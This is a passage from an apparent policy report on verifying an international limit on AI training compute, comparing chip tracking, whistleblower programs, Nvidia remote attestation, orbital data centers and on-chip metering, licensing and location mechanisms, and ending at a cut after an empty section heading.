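Scher and Thiergart give three reasons to track chips rather than look for data centers. First, a violator could divide its chips among many buildings. For example, a state might spread a forbidden run that needed 100,000 chips over 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could hide it. A state could afford to split the run even if doing so raised its cost by 30%. Second, chips are closer to what the agreement restricts. A rule that opened every medium-sized data center to inspection would cover classified government networks, and in 2024 more than 80% of the electricity that data centers used went to work other than AI. Third, very few companies can make the chips.

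TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten know of no other company that can do this step at comparable scale and quality. The memory comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors there could estimate maximum output from the floor area or the number of lithography machines, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, and compare it with the number of chips declared.

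After that, a verifier would maintain continuity of knowledge through a chain of custody, a record of who held each chip at each stage. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry where owners and data center operators record every chip and its location, and sellers report every sale. Koopmanschap and Barten would by default refuse any transfer to a place outside the system. Baker and colleagues would keep checking random samples of chips until the chips are destroyed, perhaps exempting people who own only a few.

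If inspectors cannot enter a site, they cannot complete the last stage of tracking chips, which is checking that the chips are still there. The registry can show that 5,000 chips went to a military base, but if the chips later moved to a second site, the registry might still list them at the base.

Tracking production also does not cover chips that companies have already sold. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of these chips, only public estimates that were often very uncertain. Epoch AI later traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but not the other 4.5 million, or 22% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these 4.5 million into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million belonging to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

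Untraced chips are not necessarily hidden. Some of the 4.5 million untraced chips belong to known but small companies, and a chip attributed to China without a company's name may be in an ordinary commercial data center. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that the largest secret cluster could have at most about a million chips depends on a judgment about how much more investigators could find out.

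Tracing a chip to its owner also does not show where the chip is. Epoch AI identified the facilities that house about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or roughly 3 million. At least 12.7 million therefore have a known owner but are not in any building that it identified. Epoch looked only for facilities large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, and a government could ask the owners where the other chips are. But a company or ministry with a known stock of chips could still use some of them at a site that nobody can enter. The million missing chips therefore limit the size of a cluster built from untraced chips, but a violation could be larger because it could also use chips with known owners.

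How much the missing chips matter depends on the limit. Reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 79,000 chips as fast as those in the earlier examples, or one in every 250 in the world, while reaching 10^24 FLOP would take 79, or one in every 250,000. An accounting system that lost track of 0.1% of all chips, about 20,000, would work reasonably well for a limit of 10^27 FLOP. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, those chips would be enough for about 250 forbidden runs a year.

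If production tracking works, no new chips would reach hidden sites, so chip accounting should improve with time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that states would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A secret factory could supply new hidden chips, but they consider one infeasible today because advanced chip plants are large and complex. Lower thresholds would make a secret factory more feasible, since a violator would need fewer or less advanced chips. Even then, they expect the factory to be easier to find than the data center it supplied. Scher and Thiergart are less confident about the long run, because very capable AI might find new ways to make chips without the monitored suppliers.

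Scher and Thiergart use the definition in US export controls to decide which chips count, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful of those cards are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. Tracking them would extend the system to ordinary households, which Scher and Thiergart see as a serious threat to privacy.

### Gathering the chips in monitored facilities

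Several of these difficulties would be smaller if most chips were in a few known places. Koopmanschap and Barten find this proposal only in the MIRI draft treaty, although Scher and Thiergart had already suggested it in 2024. Owners would keep their chips and still use them remotely, as cloud customers do now, but the chips would be in facilities with cameras and inspectors. Fewer sites would need guarding, fewer governments would have to agree, and an operator could cut power to a whole facility from a single point.

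As first steps, Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centers. They also suggest tighter export controls to keep chips from spreading to more countries. They concede that such controls could reduce American influence over AI elsewhere and speed up China's production of its own chips.

The proposal works only if inspectors can enter the chosen facilities. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, therefore advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. The US Air Force's plan to lease land on its bases for AI data centers would make entry harder, as would moving chips into orbit.

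### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal things that no instrument outside the site can detect, including what a training run was for and whether a declaration was false. The studies differ most on how far to rely on this evidence. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three full layers of verification, though they say the effectiveness of each is unclear. Harack and colleagues think evidence from personnel is too unreliable, and raises too many security problems, for an agreement to rest on it alone. They would use it alongside other checks, partly because states could quickly set up ways to collect it.

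A whistleblower program has to solve two practical problems. First, employees may not know what their employer has declared, and so may not recognize a violation. Baker and colleagues propose letting them read parts of the declaration in confidence. Second, employees may have no safe way to report. The studies suggest anonymous channels, rewards, regular in-person meetings with the verifiers and, in Scher and Thiergart's version, guaranteed asylum.

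Wasil and colleagues take their main precedent from finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected through their information. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money shared $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million. The case shows that large rewards can persuade insiders to come forward. But their government wanted the information, whereas an engineer at a secret military site would be reporting on the government itself.

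Inspectors can interview many employees separately and look for contradictions, which are hard to avoid when a large group has to tell the same false story. This method does not rely on anyone deciding to speak out. Scher and Thiergart propose holding the interviews in neutral countries, so inspectors would not have to enter the site, but the state would have to let the employees travel. Intelligence agencies need no such permission. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But these agencies keep their sources secret, which makes it hard to convince other countries that an accusation is true.

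All three methods work better when more people are involved. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on several well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Construction crews, suppliers and maintenance staff would add to these totals. A state determined to keep a secret could use a much smaller group, vet its members carefully and watch them. Automation makes this easier, and AI now does far more of the work of building AI than it did when Baker and colleagues wrote. They expected that some people would still be needed, including an organization's leaders, the people who oversee its AI systems, and the staff who build and maintain data centers.

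None of the studies examines a site with no staff. Baker and colleagues come closest, in a remark about underwater data centers. A state might put one on the seabed to hide it from satellites, but few companies have experience building them, and hiring one of those companies would reveal the secret to its employees. Many people would also know about an orbital data center before launch, and those who designed, built and loaded the satellites could report which chips were on board. After launch there is no maintenance crew, and only the people who send up the programs and receive the results know what the chips are computing. They may be a small team in an office that inspectors have no reason to visit.

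### Why the conclusions differ

In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues find that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years, while Koopmanschap and Barten find that the search for hidden chips will fail first. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly answer different questions. Harack and colleagues mainly ask how a state could prove what its data centers compute without giving away secrets. They leave undeclared sites largely to satellites and intelligence agencies, which they expect to limit cheating but not rule it out. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect checks on known chips to succeed, and are pessimistic only about finding undeclared ones as thresholds fall.

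The studies also differ in what they assume about access. Harack and colleagues assume that states will let others inspect and monitor the hardware. Without the political will for this, they write, AI computations "will remain largely unverifiable". They describe their assumptions as pessimistic, and most of the others are. They suppose that developers can train a model across distant data centers with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

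Baker and colleagues offer a way to combine the two findings. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to get it caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centers but only 30% of hidden clusters. A careful violator would hide its cluster, so the overall chance of detection would be about 30%. Raising the detection rate at declared sites from 95% to 99% would hardly change that figure.

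Neither finding applies to a known site that inspectors cannot enter. The difficulty of detecting hidden chips does not arise there, but the Oxford scheme cannot operate without inspected hardware. Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself and presume that it conceals a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That is reasonable for a military base, where the government could let inspectors in, but it makes little sense for a satellite, which inspectors cannot visit whether or not its owner is hiding something.

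Orbital data centers seem to be missing from this literature. Wasil and colleagues discuss satellites only as a means of observation, and Scher and Thiergart define data centers as buildings or parts of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten's search for hidden chips relies on features such as cooling equipment on the ground. The nearest case is in the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, which considers data centers in shipping containers that inspectors would examine before an army moved them to secret locations. As with a satellite, inspectors would have access before deployment. The report recommends studying whether states could verify and monitor such containers, but does not say that it would work.

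## Remote attestation on paper and in security tests

In remote attestation, a chip signs a report identifying itself and the software it started with, and someone elsewhere checks the report. Of the checks that depend on features built in at the factory, it is the closest to everyday use, because cloud customers already rely on it to decide whether a rented machine is safe for their data. It is appealing for a satellite or a closed base because only the report has to leave the site.

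### How a chip reports on itself

Suppose a state declares a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia chips and says that they run only inference, using a software package that the parties to the agreement have approved. Inspectors may not enter, but they can exchange messages with the machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain the features that Nvidia's chips would use to answer them. The exchange has five steps:

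1. During manufacture, Nvidia fixes a private signing key in each chip. No software can read this key, but anyone can check the chip's signatures with a matching public key that Nvidia vouches for.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that runs first, carries Nvidia's signature. It also records a fingerprint of what it loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The server's main processor does much the same for the software it loads.
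3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs that number together with its record and sends back the result.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values.

The random number prevents the operator from resending a valid January report in June. Nvidia runs an online service for the last step, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

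In commercial use, the customer's model arrives encrypted, and the customer releases the key only after the machine passes the check, so a machine that fails can't run the model. A state that owns its cluster already has the models and keys, so failing the check would have no consequence unless the agreement attached a penalty.

### What a valid report proves

If nobody has extracted the key and the chip records its own software accurately, a valid report proves that a chip with a key certified by Nvidia answered after the verifier sent its number, and that the chip had started with the approved firmware and settings. If 10,000 different chips send valid reports, the state has probably declared correctly that it has at least 10,000 genuine chips and that they started with the approved package. The reports do not show where the chips are, so inspectors need a separate location check.

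Attestation reports also do not show what the chips compute after start-up. Training and inference can use the same firmware and drivers. If the approved package lets the operator load any program, a chip training a model sends the same report as one answering users' questions. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Chips that started in January could train a model in March, and a new challenge in June would return the same start-up record. Attestation therefore cannot verify the state's declaration that the chips ran only inference.

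Inspectors could learn much more about the work from a valid report if the software package contained one inference program and accepted no others. But they would have to study the code and confirm that nobody could make it do anything else. Baker and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved. Even if the verifier trusts the system software, someone has to work out which code, models and data it handled, and the operator may be disguising them. Baker and colleagues still think on-chip security features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any technical check, because trusted software could log the chip's activity for confidential analysis. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also lists this use of attestation among the mechanisms that need more research.

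A start-up report also contains no count of operations, so it does not show how much computation the chips have done. At the rate in the earlier examples, 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If inspectors knew that the state had no other chips, the number of chips alone would show that it had not reached 10^27 FLOP within the year. But the number of chips could not rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take 29 days. The reports would also look the same whether the chips had worked on 10,000 separate jobs or trained one model together.

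Without a count of operations, inspectors cannot judge whether a declared total is correct. Even a correct total for this cluster would leave out any part of the run that took place elsewhere. The H100 has performance counters that track its operations, but Nvidia switches them off in the full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. Chips that meter their own work have been proposed to fill this gap.

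Chips that never report are purely a problem of completeness. If 9,400 of 10,000 declared chips answer, the other 600 may be broken, switched off, in storage or doing work the state wants to hide. An inspector in the building could check, but one who has only the reports cannot tell these cases apart. Inspectors at least know that those 600 chips exist. A chip that the state never declared receives no challenge, so inspectors would not notice its absence from the reports. They would need factory or sales records to discover it.

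Some chips cannot support remote attestation. Nvidia introduced confidential computing, its name for these protections, with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so its older chips lack them. Baker and colleagues warn that states may need to replace AI chips whose security is too weak, which would be expensive for a state with many older chips.

### How many chips the protection covers

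Attestation on these chips usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. On a Hopper or Blackwell server, an Intel or AMD processor first creates a protected virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose memory the server's operator cannot read. The virtual machine and the AI chip then establish a shared secret key to encrypt data passing between them. Programs can run on the chip only after attestation succeeds.

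How many chips one such environment can hold matters because a large training run needs thousands. Nertney and Mandakolathur described versions of the protection for eight chips in August 2025, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* was out of date when it described a limit of one chip in April 2026. Nvidia has since extended the protection to a whole rack.

| Nvidia generation | Largest group in one environment | Links between the group's AI chips | Groups needed for 10,000 chips |
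|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 chips in one server | Not encrypted | 1,250 |
| Blackwell | 8 chips in one server | Encrypted | 1,250 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 chips in one rack | Encrypted | 139 |

Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin system in January 2026, and VentureBeat called it the first to protect a full rack in this way. *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Nvidia was delivering it to the largest cloud companies by June. The rack's 72 AI chips and 36 main processors form what Nvidia calls a unified security domain.

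A domain of 72 chips is still small for a training run. At the H100 rate used in the earlier examples, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 72 chips would take more than a year to reach 10^24 FLOP. Rubin chips are much faster, but a run of 10^25 FLOP or more would normally use many racks. Inspectors would then have to combine evidence from each rack and confirm that the racks had worked together as declared.

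In a conference talk in June, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a way to extend the protection across several machines. They said that attesting dozens of processors and network switches as one trusted system is a challenge. The open problems they named included gaps in the standards for judging reports and the need to ensure that the components that respond belong to the same machine. Nvidia can therefore protect many chips at once, but its published material does not show anyone attesting a cluster of 10,000 chips as a single system.

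Training also gets less attention than inference. Nvidia says the environment can protect training data, but the detailed design it published in June for running other companies' models explicitly excludes training and fine-tuning. The performance tests also cover only inference. On a server with eight Blackwell Ultra chips, Nvidia found that the protection reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. A state would have little reason to object to a loss of that size, but training involves much more communication between chips and might slow down more.

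The product is also developing in a way that does little to help inspectors. On October 21, 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of the most advanced models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers, as Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported. The developer operates and checks the machines itself, and the data center's owner cannot see the model or the data. Under a treaty, however, the developer may be the party that inspectors suspect. A protected environment would hide its work from inspectors as effectively as from thieves, unless the treaty required software inside the environment that reported to the inspectors.

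### Whom the verifier has to trust

Attestation lets inspectors check what software the chips started with without taking the cluster owner's word for it, but they have to trust several other parties, beginning with the chip maker.

Nvidia designs the circuits that guard the key and record the software. If those circuits had a hidden flaw, every chip in the cluster could send a false report that passed verification. The factory and the packaging plant could also interfere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a backdoor inserted during design or production a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because it would spread through a whole production run. With Hopper and Blackwell, the inspectors must also trust Intel or AMD for the main processor. Vera Rubin uses Nvidia's own processor, so the inspectors have to trust fewer companies but rely more on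 Nvidia.

Whoever holds Nvidia's master keys has similar power. Each chip's private key stays inside the chip, but Nvidia uses its master keys to certify genuine chips and sign their firmware. Someone with those keys could make a counterfeit look genuine or approve altered firmware for every chip. Nvidia also runs the online service that compares reports with approved values. Inspectors could make the comparison themselves, but only if they knew which values to expect.

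Who wrote the software matters because a matching fingerprint shows only that a file is the approved one, not that it is harmless or free of mistakes. Nvidia likewise says that customers can verify which software is running in its protected containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run), but that the software may still have weaknesses.

Outsiders can inspect only part of Nvidia's code. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), independent researchers tried to reconstruct how the system works from scattered public information and experiments. Nvidia had published source code only for the kernel module, which connects the operating system to the chip, so the researchers had to make informed guesses about some of the other parts. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. A company renting servers may accept that level of openness, but a government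 relying on attestation reports for its security would probably want to inspect all the code.

These dependencies give a rival state good reasons to refuse remote attestation. If Chinese inspectors checked an American cluster of Nvidia chips, the evidence of American compliance would come from an American company, which has to obey American law. If American inspectors checked a Chinese cluster of the same chips, they might trust the evidence, but China might suspect that the chips would send more information to the United States than the agreement allowed. If the Chinese cluster used Chinese chips instead, the Americans would have to trust a Chinese manufacturer.

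States may also object on grounds of sovereignty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Petrie and colleagues, who design governance hardware but concede that fully automatic compliance checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty. The objection is strongest against functions that let foreigners switch a chip off. Attestation only reports on a chip, so it should be easier to accept, but a military site might not want to disclose even how many chips it has or which software version they run.

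Baker and colleagues suggest replacing trust in the manufacturer with designs that both sides can examine. Engineers would publish the circuits that handle start-up checks, protected computing and tamper resistance, and vet them thoroughly. Inspectors would then scan finished chips to check that the layout matched the design. This answers the political objection fairly well, since neither side would have to trust the other's company. But it depends on reliable methods for comparing a scan with a design, and on leading chip makers adopting circuits designed by others. Baker and colleagues listed both as open challenges in July 2025.

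### What the threat models leave out

A threat model sets out which attacks a product should withstand. Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model includes software attacks, attempts to reuse old messages, and "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device to a connection to read the data passing through it. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, in which an attacker stops the machine from working or communicating.

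Security researchers have published attacks that defeat some of these protections when the attacker holds the hardware. Nvidia says it does not promise that its product will withstand the more sophisticated physical attacks. This limit is reasonable for a cloud service, because the customer mainly fears a dishonest employee or another customer, and a cloud company that took its own chips apart to steal from clients would risk its business. Under a treaty, however, the cluster's owner might be a government with a specialized laboratory, years to work and a strong motive.

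*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such a government still could not easily attack a whole cluster this way, because the work on each chip would be slow and expensive. Each chip in the example has its own key, so breaking into one would not by itself let the owner forge 10,000 different reports. But separate keys offer no protection against a flaw in firmware that all the chips share.

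The same survey proposes a lower standard, borrowed from nuclear inspections, under which chips need only be tamper-evident. This makes sense where inspectors can return to examine the chips, but at a site they can't visit, the chips would have to resist tampering.

Nvidia's exclusion of denial of service also matters for inspections. If an operator cuts a server's power or network connection, the customer loses the use of the machine, but the data stay secret, so the customer's main protection has worked. An inspector, however, stops receiving reports from those chips. Nvidia also excludes the security of networks and storage outside the protected environment, and inspectors' messages to a closed site would have to cross a network that the owner controls.

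The attestation that companies sell therefore still falls well short of what a treaty would need, though the gap is narrowing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The survey predicts that engineers will be able to adapt commercial attestation for governance fairly soon, but that a version able to withstand a hostile state in possession of the chips will take considerably more research.

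### Chips that the owner cannot touch

If the main weakness of attestation is that the owner holds the hardware, putting the data center in orbit might address it. After launch, the physical attacks that Nvidia excludes from its threat model become almost impossible.

The closest published analysis, by Forethought, is about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It counts the lack of physical access as an advantage because this protects the weights against spies and disloyal staff at the site, who are among the hardest threats to stop on the ground. No existing facility meets the highest level of RAND's security framework for model weights, and a task force working on that level estimates that reaching it would take at least five years and substantial government support.

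Forethought identifies two remaining weak points, the assembly of satellites before launch and the ground stations that control them. In 2022, attackers exploited a single weakness in Viasat's ground network to disable thousands of modems across Europe without tampering with a satellite.

The analysis does not deal with treaty compliance. When the threat is theft, the owner is the defender and can guard the assembly hall and the ground stations. Under a treaty, the owner may be the one cheating, and it could use its control of both places to tamper with the chips before launch and stop their reports from reaching the inspectors afterward.

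Orbit therefore helps only if inspectors have good access before launch. If they examined all 10,000 chips, watched workers install them and stayed with the satellites until liftoff, they could be fairly confident that nobody had extracted the keys and that the reports came from the chips they had examined. They could not be as confident about chips in a closed base, even after an identical inspection, because the owner would have physical access to the chips for years afterward. If inspectors had no access before launch, the owner would have had as much time as it wanted to tamper with the chips, and inspectors could not reach them in orbit to check.

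Even with a thorough inspection, a satellite's report would reveal no more about the chips' work than one from the ground. As one way to prevent theft, Forethought suggests that the operator could launch satellites without the model on board and send it up later over an encrypted link, or train it in orbit. This would keep the model away from thieves in the assembly hall, but it would also make a treaty inspection there less useful, because inspectors could examine only the hardware.

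Chips that stop responding are also harder to check in orbit. If 9% of the chips failed each year, as Forethought assumes, about 900 of the 10,000 would have stopped responding after one year, and nobody could inspect them to confirm that they had failed. At the rate in the earlier examples, 900 working chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year. But they would be spread over about 106 satellites, with eight or nine in each. The slow links between satellites would make it difficult to train a model across them, and the chips in any one satellite could perform only about 10^23 FLOP in a year. Uncertainty about whether the chips have failed therefore matters for the strictest proposals, but much less for a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

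Chips on a satellite are also out of reach for repairs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that if an encryption method built into a chip becomes obsolete, someone has to replace the hardware. An agreement could require owners to replace affected chips on the ground, but inspectors would no longer have reason to believe a satellite's reports for the rest of its working life.

Some governments may put data centers in orbit because it keeps others out. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a brief from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, lists physical separation as an advantage of orbital data centers for critical national security work. A government that chose orbit for that reason would probably not let foreign inspectors examine its satellites before launch.

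## Chips that count, locate or limit their own use

The start-up report that a chip signs today leaves out how much the chip has computed and where it is. Researchers have designed functions, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, that would make a chip supply this information or stop working when its permission expired. If such a mechanism worked as intended and nobody could interfere with it, a verifier could measure or limit a training run inside a closed base without entering it. So far, only location checks, which reveal the least about training, have reached a widely used product.

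### Counting operations on the chip

A meter on the chip would count the operations it performs, much as an electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, every meter would show about 10^21 FLOP after 29 days, for a total of about 10^25. The verifier would not have to watch the chips between readings, because the difference between two readings is the number of operations performed in that time.

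If the 10,000 chips together performed 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a month, no single run confined to those chips and that month can have been larger. A high total is harder to interpret, because 10^26 FLOP over a year could come from ten runs of 10^25 FLOP or from answering users' questions. A simple counter cannot distinguish pre-training, which Heim and Koessler would count, from inference, which they would not. When the total is high, the verifier also needs a record of what the operations were for.

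In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester compares three ways of building a meter. The cheapest is to adapt the performance counters already on the H100 and add a maximum set by a license, as researchers at RAND have suggested. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because engineers made the counters for debugging and left them accessible through the firmware. It might suit domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow. The other two use small security blocks or a separate processor, and they do more than count.

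### Licenses that run out

A meter becomes a limit if the chip stops at a preset total, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. With a license, a regulator can raise the total bit by bit:

1. The chip maker builds the regulator's public key permanently into the chip.
2. The chip produces a random number, which the operator passes on to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs a license that contains this number and states how much computation it allows.
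4. The chip checks the signature and adds the amount to its allowance. As in attestation, the random number prevents reuse.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops.

A license for 10^21 FLOP would keep a chip in the example running for 29 days.

Petrie proposed a firmware version in 2024, which Koopmanschap and Barten think would reduce the need for inspectors. Another of Petrie's designs puts a license check in each of thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block works independently and controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. When a block's allowance runs out, it halts that circuitry, and the resulting faults make the chip useless. Having many blocks is a safeguard, because disabling one leaves the others working.

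The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attacks that measure or disturb the circuit, judging by how much such protection adds to the circuits in smartcards and payment terminals. Even if this protection tripled the size of every block, the total would be only 1.5% of the chip. The more serious weakness is that the blocks are exposed all over the chip's surface, with no single barrier around them.

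In one version RAND describes, an expired license cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. At that speed, the 10,000 chips would take 290 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and almost eight years to reach 10^25, so the slowdown would be a strong limit under most of the proposed thresholds but not under the strictest. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to features on finished Intel processors.

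Licenses have an advantage over meters at closed sites. A meter is useful only if its readings reach the verifier, and the owner can block them. A regulator that issues licenses knows how much computation it has allowed even if the site sends nothing back, and the chips cannot have done more than that as long as their security holds.

Six of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include an off-switch or licensing through firmware. Four include an off-switch, three include firmware licensing, and only Scher and Thiergart's report includes both.

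### A second processor to watch the first

Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, which puts the checks in a separate "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The guarantee processor monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the chip, and encrypts and authenticates what leaves. If sensors detect an intrusion, the system wipes its secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

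The processor could therefore record much more than a counter could. According to Ansari, the record could include the amount of computation used, without double counting, and fingerprints of the training data. It could also be used to prove that the chips did not do something.

Showing that chips were not used for a large training run requires accounting for their time. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 6.9 million. If trustworthy records account for 90% of the available chip-hours, the remaining 720,000 would be enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP but not for one of 10^25. A lower limit would therefore require more complete records.

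The records also have to be true. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a guarantee processor could compare the contents of a chip's memory with the work its owner declared. Researchers have worked on a related method called proof of training. The developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model and records which data came next, so that a verifier can rerun a few stretches of the training on hardware that both sides trust. In Yonadav Shavit's version, firmware on the chip saves the copies and sends fingerprints of them to a server that the verifier trusts. Shavit leaves secure and efficient protocols for this to future work.

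Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of FlexHEG is feasible, but say early versions may be less secure and handle only simpler rules. They expect a high standard of physical security to take several years. But in November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Fitting it would require physical access to every chip, and therefore the owner's cooperation.

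A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks, but if it fails, all the protection is lost. Ansari also notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all the chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it down. The delay would matter most for training.

A guarantee processor could also control which other chips its own chip communicates with. RAND describes a similar mechanism, a "Fixed Set", in which an approved group of chips communicates at full speed but has only a slow connection to everything outside. The US Commerce Department once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, the 200-gigabyte gradient in the earlier example would take more than three minutes to leave the group, while users' requests and answers would pass easily. Scher and Thiergart's example group of 128 chips would need more than seven months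 to reach 10^24 FLOP by itself at the rate used above.

Training needs less communication between chips every year, which makes it harder to restrict by capping communication speed. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has worked out which cap would stop the largest training runs without also blocking legitimate scientific computing.

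### Location from the delay of a signal

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the answer takes.

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's signed answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,500 km away. It is probably much closer, because light in glass fiber travels only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

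A radius of 1,500 km can be enough to check whether a chip is in a country where export controls forbid it. Mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore at its nearest point, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

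Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 analysis Ansari calls the most detailed, conclude that engineers could soon add location checks in software at low cost. They estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The checks could use the protected environment that the H100 already has. In a stronger variant, called region locking, a chip that cannot confirm its location stops working.

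The check locates the key that signs the answer, not the chip itself, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart therefore regard protecting the key as the main security problem.

Even a location check that works perfectly is of limited use at a known site. If it is accurate to 20 miles, it can confirm that 5,000 declared chips are still near a military base, but it can't show whether they are in the declared building or what they are computing. It would be more useful for catching chips moved to another country, because their responses would start to arrive too late or stop altogether.

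### How ready the designs are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a production system or working prototype, and a "near-term" one needs only engineering work. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has a clear way to build a "speculative" one. The table gives the ratings for the designs in this section, with physical inspection for comparison.

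| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Location by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Location built into hardware that strongly resists tampering | Requires R&D |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Limits on connections, built into the chip | Speculative |
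| Approval of a training run by several parties' keys | Speculative |

The main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Most of those that work today, such as cloud companies' billing records, export controls and power meters, help a government supervise companies under its own laws. Ansari counts six mechanisms as verification, meaning that they let one party confirm another's claims. Of these, only physical inspection can be deployed today. States that wanted a treaty now would therefore have to rely on inspection, which is impossible at sites closed to inspectors.

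The ratings are one researcher's judgments, based on published work rather than tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Companies may have made progress that they have not published. But a separate review by Barnett and colleagues supports the low rating for metering, as it also found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Location checks are further along. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that the signal-delay method had been demonstrated on H100s by May 2026.

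Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If companies had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread five and a half to eight years later, between late 2031 and spring 2034. Better engineering would not speed up the second stage much, because it depends on how quickly owners replace their old chips.

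Ansari argues that time may run out for governments to require new functions, because they can do so only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Estimates of how soon China could make comparable chips in quantity range from a few years to decades. A game-theoretic study that Ansari cites suggests that strict export controls might bring that date forward by giving Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips. A function included only in American designs would provide no information about a Chinese cluster built with Chinese chips.

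### What has reached products and law

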